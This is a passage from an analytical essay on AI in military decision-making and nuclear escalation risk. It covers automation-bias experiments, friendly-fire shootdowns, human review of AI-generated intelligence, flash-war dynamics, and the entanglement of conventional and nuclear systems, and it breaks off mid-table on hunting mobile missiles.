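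Early experiments tested people in simulated cockpits. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it caught the event only 59 percent of the time, while students without the aid caught 97 percent of the same events. Related experiments found similar mistakes among airline pilots, some of whom later remembered extra signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown.

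The largest test in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and urban areas of China and Russia. Participants looked at a series of aircraft images and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They completed five practice rounds, then ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these ten, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

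Participants with the least exposure to AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. However, few real experts took part, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The over-reliance is a concern for a military whose strategy is to give AI models to all three million of its staff, many of whom probably know only a little about AI.

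Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test on 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough to check it, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI.

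The percentages include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were about as good, the cadets gave up roughly 11 percent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the civilians roughly 35 percent. But 52 percent is barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have been sensible.

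The cadets changed their answers more often when they heard that their adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they heard it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps people judge how far to trust a system. But their design can't separate the effect of training from the effects of who gets into West Point or of the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared. The task was also very different from assessing a cargo, because the cadets identified silhouettes with a guide on the screen that showed the right answer, and no such guide exists for a cargo.

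Experience gave less protection in a harder task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that the radiologists believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only about 45 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 percent. Intelligence analysis probably resembles this task more than the aircraft task, because the evidence is ambiguous and a wrong suggestion can affect how an analyst interprets it.

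More accurate tools may not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool gets 5 percent of reports wrong and its users catch 80 percent of the errors, so 1 percent of all reports go out wrong. If an improved version gets only 1 percent wrong, but its users relax and catch only 20 percent of the errors, 0.8 percent of reports still go out wrong, even though the tool makes one-fifth as many errors. These numbers are invented, and users might not relax that much, but they show why you can't tell from a model's test score how reliable its users will be.

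### Rejecting advice that is right

People also ignore machines that are correct, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

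The West Point study's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent of cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of civilians' trials, are misleadingly high compared with those for automation bias. They appear to include every trial in which a participant received correct advice and did not switch, even if the first answer was already right, so the study provides little evidence of how often people distrust good advice.

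Distrust of AI has drawbacks in intelligence work too. Fortune (2024) describes an AI-assisted study of Chinese fentanyl trafficking that far outperformed analysts working without AI. An agency that banned such tools after the ship incident would make fewer errors of that kind but miss more real shipments. Training that makes officers more sceptical in general could have the same effect. Officers need access to the underlying evidence to tell good output from bad.

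### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system that long predates language models, shows that automation bias can be deadly in combat. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, the system meant to identify it as friendly did not work, and the operators had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed the pilot after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander had ordered the launchers to be ready but not to fire, and the system, which was in an automatic mode, fired.

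A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army trained operators to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each real target. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification will cause some friendly aircraft to be identified as targets.

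Both crews were "in the loop" in that they could have stopped the engagement, but they lacked time and a second source of information that might have contradicted what the screen showed. Commanders can respond to such cases by slowing the system down, but only if the threat allows it.

In a more recent shootdown with a related cause, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two American fighters over the Red Sea in December 2024 and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. The ship's data link had been down for about three hours that evening. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators pointed to the ship's crew's "expectation and false belief" that the link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly. The ship's crew took the lack of a friendly signal, which reflected the state of their own equipment, as information about the aircraft.

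### Overload, numbing and false confidence

A national leader in a nuclear crisis will rely on summaries rather than check source documents such as a ship's manifest. Two groups of critics worry about different ways AI could distort those summaries.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin is a security scholar at Stanford. Their argument builds on the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In an earlier chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) wrote that leaders need to recognise when a decision requires slow thinking, especially when the consequences are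 extreme and outside their experience. Someone with too much to read and too little time is likely to rely on intuition.

People's intuitions about large numbers of deaths are poor. Emotional responses fade as the number of victims grows, an effect called psychic numbing. For example, if the emotional weight of N deaths grew with the square root of N, cutting deaths from 8,000 to zero would remove about 89 units of weight. Cutting them from 20,000 to 12,000 would remove only about 32, although it would also save 8,000 lives.

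*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tested this in an autumn 2024 survey of 2,957 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was sure to win on the ground. They could continue the war, with up to 40,000 American troops projected to die, or end it with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. As the numbing theory predicts, support for a strike was lower when it cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it cut them from 8,000 to zero. Part of that gap may reflect the appeal of avoiding American deaths entirely.

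Participants in the experiment later saw both strikes side by side with the ground war. Some who had been appalled by a strike that killed thousands came to accept it as a lesser evil than one that would kill millions. This finding may apply more directly to AI, because planning software that generates many options could make a terrible one look moderate by listing it beside a worse one, even if nobody intended that.

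However, the study did not involve AI, and its participants were answering an online survey with no responsibility for the result. Human planners have also given presidents menus of nuclear options for decades. The study shows that the weaknesses Slovic and Lin describe exist in the public. Whether AI makes them worse in leaders is still conjecture, and Slovic and Lin themselves recommend decision-support systems to counteract such biases.

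Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more concerned with false confidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big effort to apply AI to intelligence. He thinks a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is relatively easy to agree on but would not address a subtler danger. An error in a conventional sensor, an intelligence tool or a chatbot could pass from system to system and shape what a president believes, and the president might not know that AI had played any part. Shanahan considered language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wrote this about six months before the ship incident, in which an error spread in much the same way but led towards a boarding rather than a nuclear decision.

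Easing one of these worries makes the other worse. A summary reduces overload by leaving things out, but what it leaves out may be what would have made a reader suspicious. If a leader demands all the evidence, the overload returns.

Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support planning for nuclear options. In the ship case, a label might have prompted an earlier review, since officials apparently learned of the chatbot only when they looked closely. But if nearly every report carries a label because someone used a chatbot to tidy the grammar, readers will soon stop noticing it. Disclosure would be more useful if it identified which claims came from a model and what source supports each one.

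### Did the human check work?

In response to the alarm over the Chinese ship, Toyo Keizai argues that the safeguard worked because people kept the final decision, rechecked the intelligence and stopped the operation. This argument has some merit, since commanders did not board the ship and none of the accounts suggests that anyone had authorised an attack on it.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error arose under direct human supervision. A person asked the question, accepted the answer and sent out the report, and other people acted on it before someone stopped the mistake. CNN's sources have not settled whether the final review was required or happened by luck. The difference matters because a rule that officials must verify such a report before every boarding would be a safeguard, whereas a military can't count on a suspicious officer happening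 to be on duty each time, as Stanislav Petrov was in 1983.

One success is also weak evidence of how often checking works. A source told CNN that similar AI errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. If reviewers caught 95 percent of serious errors, they would have a 36 percent chance of catching 20 in a row (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The public has no figures for the share of serious errors caught or for how many occur. Secrecy could hide both errors that reviewers routinely caught and errors that nobody caught, so checking could look either less or more reliable than it is.

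At least one intelligence error in the same war was not caught before a strike. On the war's first day, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Military Times reports, citing people briefed on preliminary findings, that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. It also reports that officials had not said whether a person had verified the target. The failure may have had little to do with AI, since old data would have misled human planners too, as it did in Belgrade. But American forces used AI-enabled software to hit more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at the same time, so each check can take longer than that, but a faster pace requires more skilled checkers.

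The military may not have enough people to check AI-generated intelligence. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Shanahan says there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, but he also says that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Automation can reduce their number further. Kahn and colleagues report that one army corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those 2,000 would have caught errors, though most were not there for that purpose.

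Sometimes the rules are at fault rather than the person checking. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that officers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite an error rate of up to 10 percent. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide is probably wrong, and they attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If they are right, training officers to resist automation bias would have changed little, because the officers were following policy.

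Software changes can help with some of these errors. Keating reports that after the Minab strike, Palantir modified Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That could catch a stale record if a newer one exists in the system. It would not catch a claim that a chatbot had invented and an analyst had already filed as a report, because the report would be part of the underlying intelligence.

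Human checking works best when there is time for it. A cargo ship moves slowly and stays at sea for days, so officials could have held the aircraft on the ground while someone read the manifest. A commander facing incoming missiles, or a target that will move within minutes, takes a greater risk by waiting for someone to check.

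## Faster fighting and attacks that touch nuclear systems

A conventional war between nuclear-armed states could turn nuclear without anyone having planned it. If both sides use automated systems, these may react to each other before an officer has time to check what happened, and the fighting could escalate faster than either government can control. The war could also turn nuclear through entanglement, the sharing of equipment by nuclear and conventional forces, if an attack on conventional forces damaged nuclear ones.

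### From detection to strike

The Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, uses AI to save time. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, image-recognition models scan live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then compares the aircraft and missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

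Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Suppose a targeting decision took 100 minutes, split that way, and software cut the gathering to 3 minutes. The whole job would then take 6 minutes, half of it human analysis, and a commander who wanted to go even faster would have little else to cut. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, warns that militaries may give up human consideration for speed in this way.

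### The flash crash as an analogy

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash war", in which two automated forces could escalate before people step in, among the common worries about military AI. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly.

On May 6, 2010, a trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which raised the volume and made the trader's program sell faster. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American market regulators CFTC and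 SEC, found that in one 14-second stretch the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

A simplified equation shows when such a loop runs away. If V is the volume in each minute, b is unrelated trading, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, then

V(next minute) = b + 0.09 × k × V(this minute)

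When k is 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times b. When k exceeds about 11, 0.09 × k is greater than 1 and the volume grows without limit, even if no program in the loop malfunctions.

Two automated forces could form a similar loop. If each responded to an attack within 10 seconds, using 1.2 times as much force, they would exchange 30 responses in the five minutes officers might need to understand what was happening. The last response would be about 237 times the size of the original attack. If a person had to approve each response and took five minutes to do so, there would be only one response in the same period.

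Real forces would run out of ammunition long before that, and the analogy fails in other ways too. Missiles need launchers, fuel and time to fly, and ships and aircraft need hours to get into position. Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed and doesn't face these logistical limits, will probably see the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI. A cyberattack that reached a warning or communications network could matter a great deal, but it would not by itself cause a nuclear launch.

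In other respects war is more dangerous than the market. At 2:45:28 that afternoon, the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices then stabilised, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades. In a war, no authority has the power to stop both armies, as Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018), and no one can undo the sinking of a ship. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn how they affect one another, whereas rival military systems may interact for the first time in a war.

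The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that militaries build "circuit breakers" of their own. Commanders are unlikely to want a complete halt, because a force that pauses alone lets its enemy fire unopposed. A narrower rule seems more practical. A ship's defences could shoot down incoming missiles automatically but need an officer's order to fire at the launchers, especially those on the enemy's territory. Interceptions give the enemy much less to respond to, so the loop of retaliation would tend to die out.

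### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports the best-known wargame of such a conflict, in which human players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also used the systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This combination is worrying because a player who hands control to a machine to look determined also gives up the chance to reconsider.

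Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a conflict. A ship's captain may see that an opponent missed on purpose, while a program might record only that the opponent fired. They also judged that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

The game shows that people can set up automated forces that escalate against their wishes. It can't show how often this would happen, because players and rules stood in for real commanders and software, and RAND called the work exploratory. The game also predates today's language models, which are much better at interpreting what people mean but may not be better at interpreting a missile launch.

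### AI targeting in the Iran war

The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 provided the first evidence from a large American campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted messages, proposed which unit should strike and with what weapon, and could use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react".

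It is hard to say how much of the pace came from AI. CSIS describes the thousand targets on the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven, and an anonymous official quoted in a book on the project credits language models with a further fivefold gain in speed. But the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven, declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how it had performed in the war, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear how American forces were using AI. The first-day figure also partly reflects preparation and the number of available weapons, because planners can draw up the first day's list long in advance. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, notes that Israel claimed 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours of its September 2024 campaign in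 Lebanon.

The war also tested only part of the flash-war idea, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and no system that could react as fast as the other side's. The types of target may be the most relevant evidence for a war between great powers. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites, together more than a quarter of the total. In China or Russia, some such sites would also serve nuclear forces.

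### How conventional attacks become nuclear threats

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, described this danger in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), using NATO's northern flank as his example. NATO would have wanted to fight the Soviet Northern Fleet to protect Atlantic shipping, but the fleet's home waters also sheltered many of the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. A campaign against attack submarines would have sunk some missile submarines too, because the two are hard to tell apart under water. Bombing air defences to help conventional aircraft would also have opened a path for nuclear bombers.

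*Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) treats nuclear pressure as a "natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting, which can arise without a malfunction or a reckless leader. Posen's explanation is that armed forces prefer to attack, their opponents cannot tell how far the attack will go, and the confusion of war hides evidence that might reassure them. Someone still has to decide to use nuclear weapons, but they do so under pressures that the other side never meant to create.

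The later version of the argument concerns sensors and communications far from the battlefield. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways in which conventional attacks on them could lead to nuclear use:

- Under crisis instability, a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces. It may disperse them, threaten to use them, let field commanders launch them or, in an extreme case, fire first.
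- Under misinterpreted warning, a state takes an attack on its sensors as preparation for a nuclear strike. This can happen even if its own weapons would survive one.
- Under the damage-limitation window, a state plans to protect itself by destroying enemy nuclear weapons in a war and fears losing the sensors it needs to do so. It may act before that option disappears.

James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks an American attempt to limit damage in this way would almost certainly fail against China or Russia. But leaders may not know that and might escalate to keep a useless option.

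Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls a conventional strike on a system used for both nuclear and conventional operations an "incidental attack" if it is meant to weaken the enemy's conventional operations. Such attacks are becoming more likely because conventional weapons can now reach more of these systems, militaries use the same networks for nuclear and conventional war, and all three great powers plan to strike command systems. The United States also cut its spare capacity after the Cold War to save money.

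AI could add to this through ordinary target planning. A program that ranks targets by their value to the enemy's conventional defence would put a shared radar near the top unless someone had set it to account for the nuclear consequences. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also warn that AI may make non-nuclear weapons, including those of states without nuclear arms, more capable of attacking nuclear command systems.

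### A strike on a warning satellite

Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, suggests the case of a war in the western Pacific in which regional defences are working well against conventional missiles. American early-warning satellites also show those defences where to look for the missiles.

| Event | What the side acting intends | What the other side can and cannot tell |
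|---|---|---|
| China fires conventional missiles at American bases in Japan | To ground American aircraft | Satellites show the launches, but not which warheads the missiles carry |
| American defences, alerted by satellite, stop most of them | To protect the bases | China can infer that the satellites are helping |
| China disables a satellite with a laser | To get its conventional missiles through | The United States knows it has lost a sensor, but may not know at once whether the cause was a fault or an attack, or what will follow |
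| China moves mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases | To protect them from American strikes | The United States may see the movement, but not the reason for it |
| The United States puts bombers on alert and sends submarines to sea | To protect its forces and discourage an attack | China sees steps that would also precede an American nuclear strike |

In 2014 the head of US Space Command said that losing a single early-warning satellite could end the country's ability to watch continuously for every possible launch. Acton expected the system to shrink to six such satellites, though the United States has since begun adding smaller ones in lower orbits.

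An American president would have to judge whether an attack on the satellite means a nuclear strike is coming. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike. China would attack the satellite 90 percent of the time if it were preparing one, and 30 percent of the time if it were fighting only a conventional war. By Bayes' rule, the attack raises the probability of a coming nuclear strike to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.294), or about 6 percent. Now suppose the satellite served only nuclear warning, so China would attack it just 1 percent of the time in a conventional war. The same attack would then raise the probability to about 65 percent.

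An attack on a shared satellite is therefore much weaker evidence of nuclear intent, but it is also much more likely, at 31 percent in this example compared with about 3 percent for the separate satellite. Sharing equipment makes alarming events more common and each one harder to interpret. A president who understood this would have good reason to wait, because treating the attack like one on a separate satellite would overestimate the danger more than tenfold.

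Losing the satellite also makes later alarms harder to verify, because officers can no longer compare radar warnings of incoming missiles with that satellite's data.

A simulation of a conflict with China, which the US Department of Defense (2014) has partly released, gives some evidence that protective moves can be misread. The Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The American side mistook this for a show of resolve and sent missile submarines out of port. When the Chinese side later deployed its own submarines as a deliberate signal, the Americans did not detect them.

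In 2018 the American government tried to deter such attacks by warning that it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear strikes on its warning and command systems. Acton considered the threat disproportionate because disabling a satellite would probably kill nobody. He preferred spreading 20 or 30 small sensors across other satellites, so that losing one would matter less.

### The case against entanglement

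In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that the theory depends on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. A government that fears for its arsenal could instead negotiate, surrender, keep fighting conventionally, hide its mobile missiles or send its submarines to sea. Starting a nuclear war against a state with second-strike capability is worse than nearly all of these options, because it invites the attack the government fears.

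They also think a government would rarely have time to launch before an attack landed. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away would arrive in six minutes. In that time the government would have to identify it, decide, send the order and launch. Once the bomber had dropped conventional bombs, the reason to launch would be gone. They think shared systems may even help keep the peace, because an attacker would have more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder.

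These are good arguments against a sudden, deliberate first strike, and Acton partly agrees. In *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, he sees little reason for the United States to fire nuclear weapons on detecting a Chinese missile that might carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because the US arsenal would survive the impact. The arguments are weaker against the slower sequence in the satellite case, where each side takes steps short of launch and the other misreads them. Kroenig and Massa concede that alerts and looser control over weapons might raise the risk of an accident. Their case also relied on China having poor early warning and being unprepared to launch quickly, and the Pentagon now believes China is correcting both.

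History does little to settle the dispute. Kroenig and Massa stress that nuclear powers have for decades used and threatened systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces without nuclear escalation. Acton replies that American cruise missiles used near Russia never struck Russia itself, and says there is almost no evidence on either side of the dispute about such weapons. Recent wars have supplied a little more evidence.

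### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over the next three days the fighting spread to air bases. One of the bases India hit, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. The remark may have been partly for effect, but a missile flying at roughly a kilometre a second would leave that little time if radar detected it 30 to 45 kilometres away. Such a short warning also supports Kroenig and Massa's point about timing, since Pakistan could hardly have launched anything before the missile landed and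 the type of warhead became obvious. The more dangerous period would have come afterwards, if Pakistan's leaders had concluded that further strikes would hit the people and communication links that control their nuclear arsenal.

On 10 May, Pakistani officials said that the body in charge of the country's nuclear weapons would meet. The defence minister then denied that a meeting was planned. A ceasefire began the same day, after American officials had pressed both governments. Three weeks later, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, said that neither side had moved towards using nuclear weapons, but that nobody could rule out a miscalculation in a future crisis.

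### Strikes on Russian bombers and radars

Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces more directly. In May 2024 its drones reached two early-warning radar sites, at Armavir in the south and near Orsk on the border with Kazakhstan. Ukraine and the United States, though allies, disagreed about what the radars were for. A Ukrainian official said they tracked Ukrainian weapons, while American officials doubted that the radars contributed to the war and told Kyiv that the attacks worried them.

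On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks at air bases deep inside Russia. Ukrainian officials said AI helped guide some of the drones when they lost their radio links. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia had been using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

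Since 2020, Russia had stated in its published doctrine that attacks on sites essential to its nuclear response could justify using nuclear weapons. It answered these attacks with conventional missiles and drones.

### Restraint or luck

The absence of nuclear use in these three episodes proves little, because even if each had carried a 63 percent chance of it, all three would have passed without it about one time in twenty. The governments' behaviour is more informative. Neither Pakistan nor Russia is publicly known to have prepared a nuclear launch, and both had other ways to respond. This favours the view that leaders recognise when attacks are limited and strongly want to avoid nuclear war.

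Luck may explain the restraint, since it depended on circumstances. A missile that missed Nur Khan might have hit the nuclear headquarters nearby. The India-Pakistan fighting lasted only four days, with outsiders pressing for a halt, and a longer war would have created many more chances for error. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to treat damage to a radar as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack, and most of Russia's arsenal was never in danger.

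Restraint explains the outcomes better than luck does. But a war between the United States and China could combine nuclear weapons on both sides, attacks on warning systems, and hundreds of strikes a day, which did not all occur together in any of these cases. A single misread strike may be very unlikely to cause nuclear use, but the risk could still matter in a campaign with many such strikes. If each strike on a shared system carried an assumed 1 in 1,000 risk of nuclear use, 100 independent strikes would carry a risk of about 10 percent.

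### Time gained and time used

Faster analysis might reduce these dangers. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, shares Hays's hope that AI could give leaders more time. He expects the extra time to come from detecting an attack sooner and combining intelligence more quickly.

The argument works better for nuclear warning than for conventional targeting. If software cuts the assessment of an alarm from four minutes to one, a president whose submarines would survive the attack loses nothing by using the other three minutes to think. But a commander who saves the same three minutes while hunting a mobile launcher has a strong reason to fire sooner, before the launcher moves.

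AI could also help before a strike by flagging targets that may have a nuclear role and sending them to a senior officer for review. This would slow only a small part of a campaign, but planners would need to know which enemy systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and governments keep that secret. Acton's cheapest proposal, which needs no new software, is to make one senior official responsible for ensuring that war plans account for these risks, so that someone has considered the danger of attacking a shared satellite before a program recommends it.

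## Whether AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and destroy

An attack on a shared satellite or radar threatens nuclear weapons as a side effect. A government could also try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once to prevent retaliation, which strategists call a disarming first strike. For decades such a strike has looked almost impossible against a major power, mainly because submarines and missile trucks are hard to find. AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data, so analysts now disagree about whether those weapons can still be hidden.

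### What a state does when it fears a disarming strike

Suppose a government would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival attacked first. If the rival has a secure second-strike capability, attacking first would still bring retaliation causing, say, 95 units of damage. The expected damage from waiting is 100 × p, where p is the probability that the rival is about to attack, so attacking first reduces expected damage only if p exceeds 95 percent. If the government believed it could destroy most of the rival's weapons and limit the damage from retaliation to 40 units, the threshold would fall to 40 percent.

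These are all estimates, and a government acts on its estimates even when they are wrong. A state that thinks its rival is tempted to attack has more reason to attack first, and the rival knows this and becomes more afraid too. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

A state that fears for its own weapons but cannot disarm its rival gains much less by attacking. China, for example, has about 620 warheads and could not destroy the American arsenal. A state in this position is more likely to disperse its missiles, build more of them or adopt launch on warning. But dispersal can look like preparation for war, and launch on warning leaves less time to discover a false alarm. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, lists arms races, higher alert levels and mutual distrust among the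 effects of this fear.

Theorists disagree about how many weapons have to survive for deterrence to work. Some think even a small chance of losing a city or two would deter almost anyone. Others want retaliation to be certain, because deterrence has to work even on an enraged or desperate enemy. According to Press, nearly every nuclear-armed state has planned its forces to meet the stricter standard, and China, long the exception, now does so too.

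Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the fear also affects how states use AI. A government that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces, while one that doubts it may accept automation that makes escalation at machine speed more likely. This is plausible, but Horowitz says there is too little evidence yet to test it.

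### Accuracy and the silo

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable. They argue that more accurate warheads are making hardened silos easier to destroy, and that better sensors are making missiles on trucks and submarines harder to hide.

The effect of accuracy is easy to calculate. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, and its median miss distance is m, then

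chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((R/m)²)

When the lethal radius R and the miss distance m are both 180 metres, the chance of destroying the target is 50 percent. Halving the miss distance raises it to 94 percent. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the 2017 article, estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. For a pair of warheads from land-based missiles, Press estimates that the chance rose from 79 to 96 percent.

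China has built about 320 new silos. If they are as hardened as the Russian ones in Press's calculation, a strike with two warheads on each would leave about 13 intact on average. A third warhead on each would reduce that to two or three, but the attack would then take 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States deploys. Some of the silos may be empty, but an attacker would have to hit every one it could not confirm was empty.

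AI contributed little to these gains, which came mostly from better guidance instruments. AI matters for finding mobile weapons, which a state will depend on more if it loses confidence in its silos.

### Hunting a missile on a truck

To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker has to find, identify, track and strike it, then confirm that the strike succeeded. AI could help with every step, but each also has physical limits.

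| Step | What AI could add | What limits it on land | What limits it at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Scans every image and recording, and suggests likely hiding places | Tunnels, bridges and gaps between satellite passes | Seawater blocks light and most radio waves |
| Identify | Separates targets from similar objects or noise | Camouflage and decoys | Quiet submarines are hard to tell from background noise |
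| Track | Links sightings from different sensors and predicts routes | A launcher out of view can change direction | Hunters can lose contact for days |
| Strike | Matches weapons to targets faster | The launcher moves while the missile flies | The weapon must reach a submarine that may be far away and deep |
| Confirm | Compares data from before and after the attack | Smoke, dust and wrecked decoys | A sunken submarine may leave little to see |

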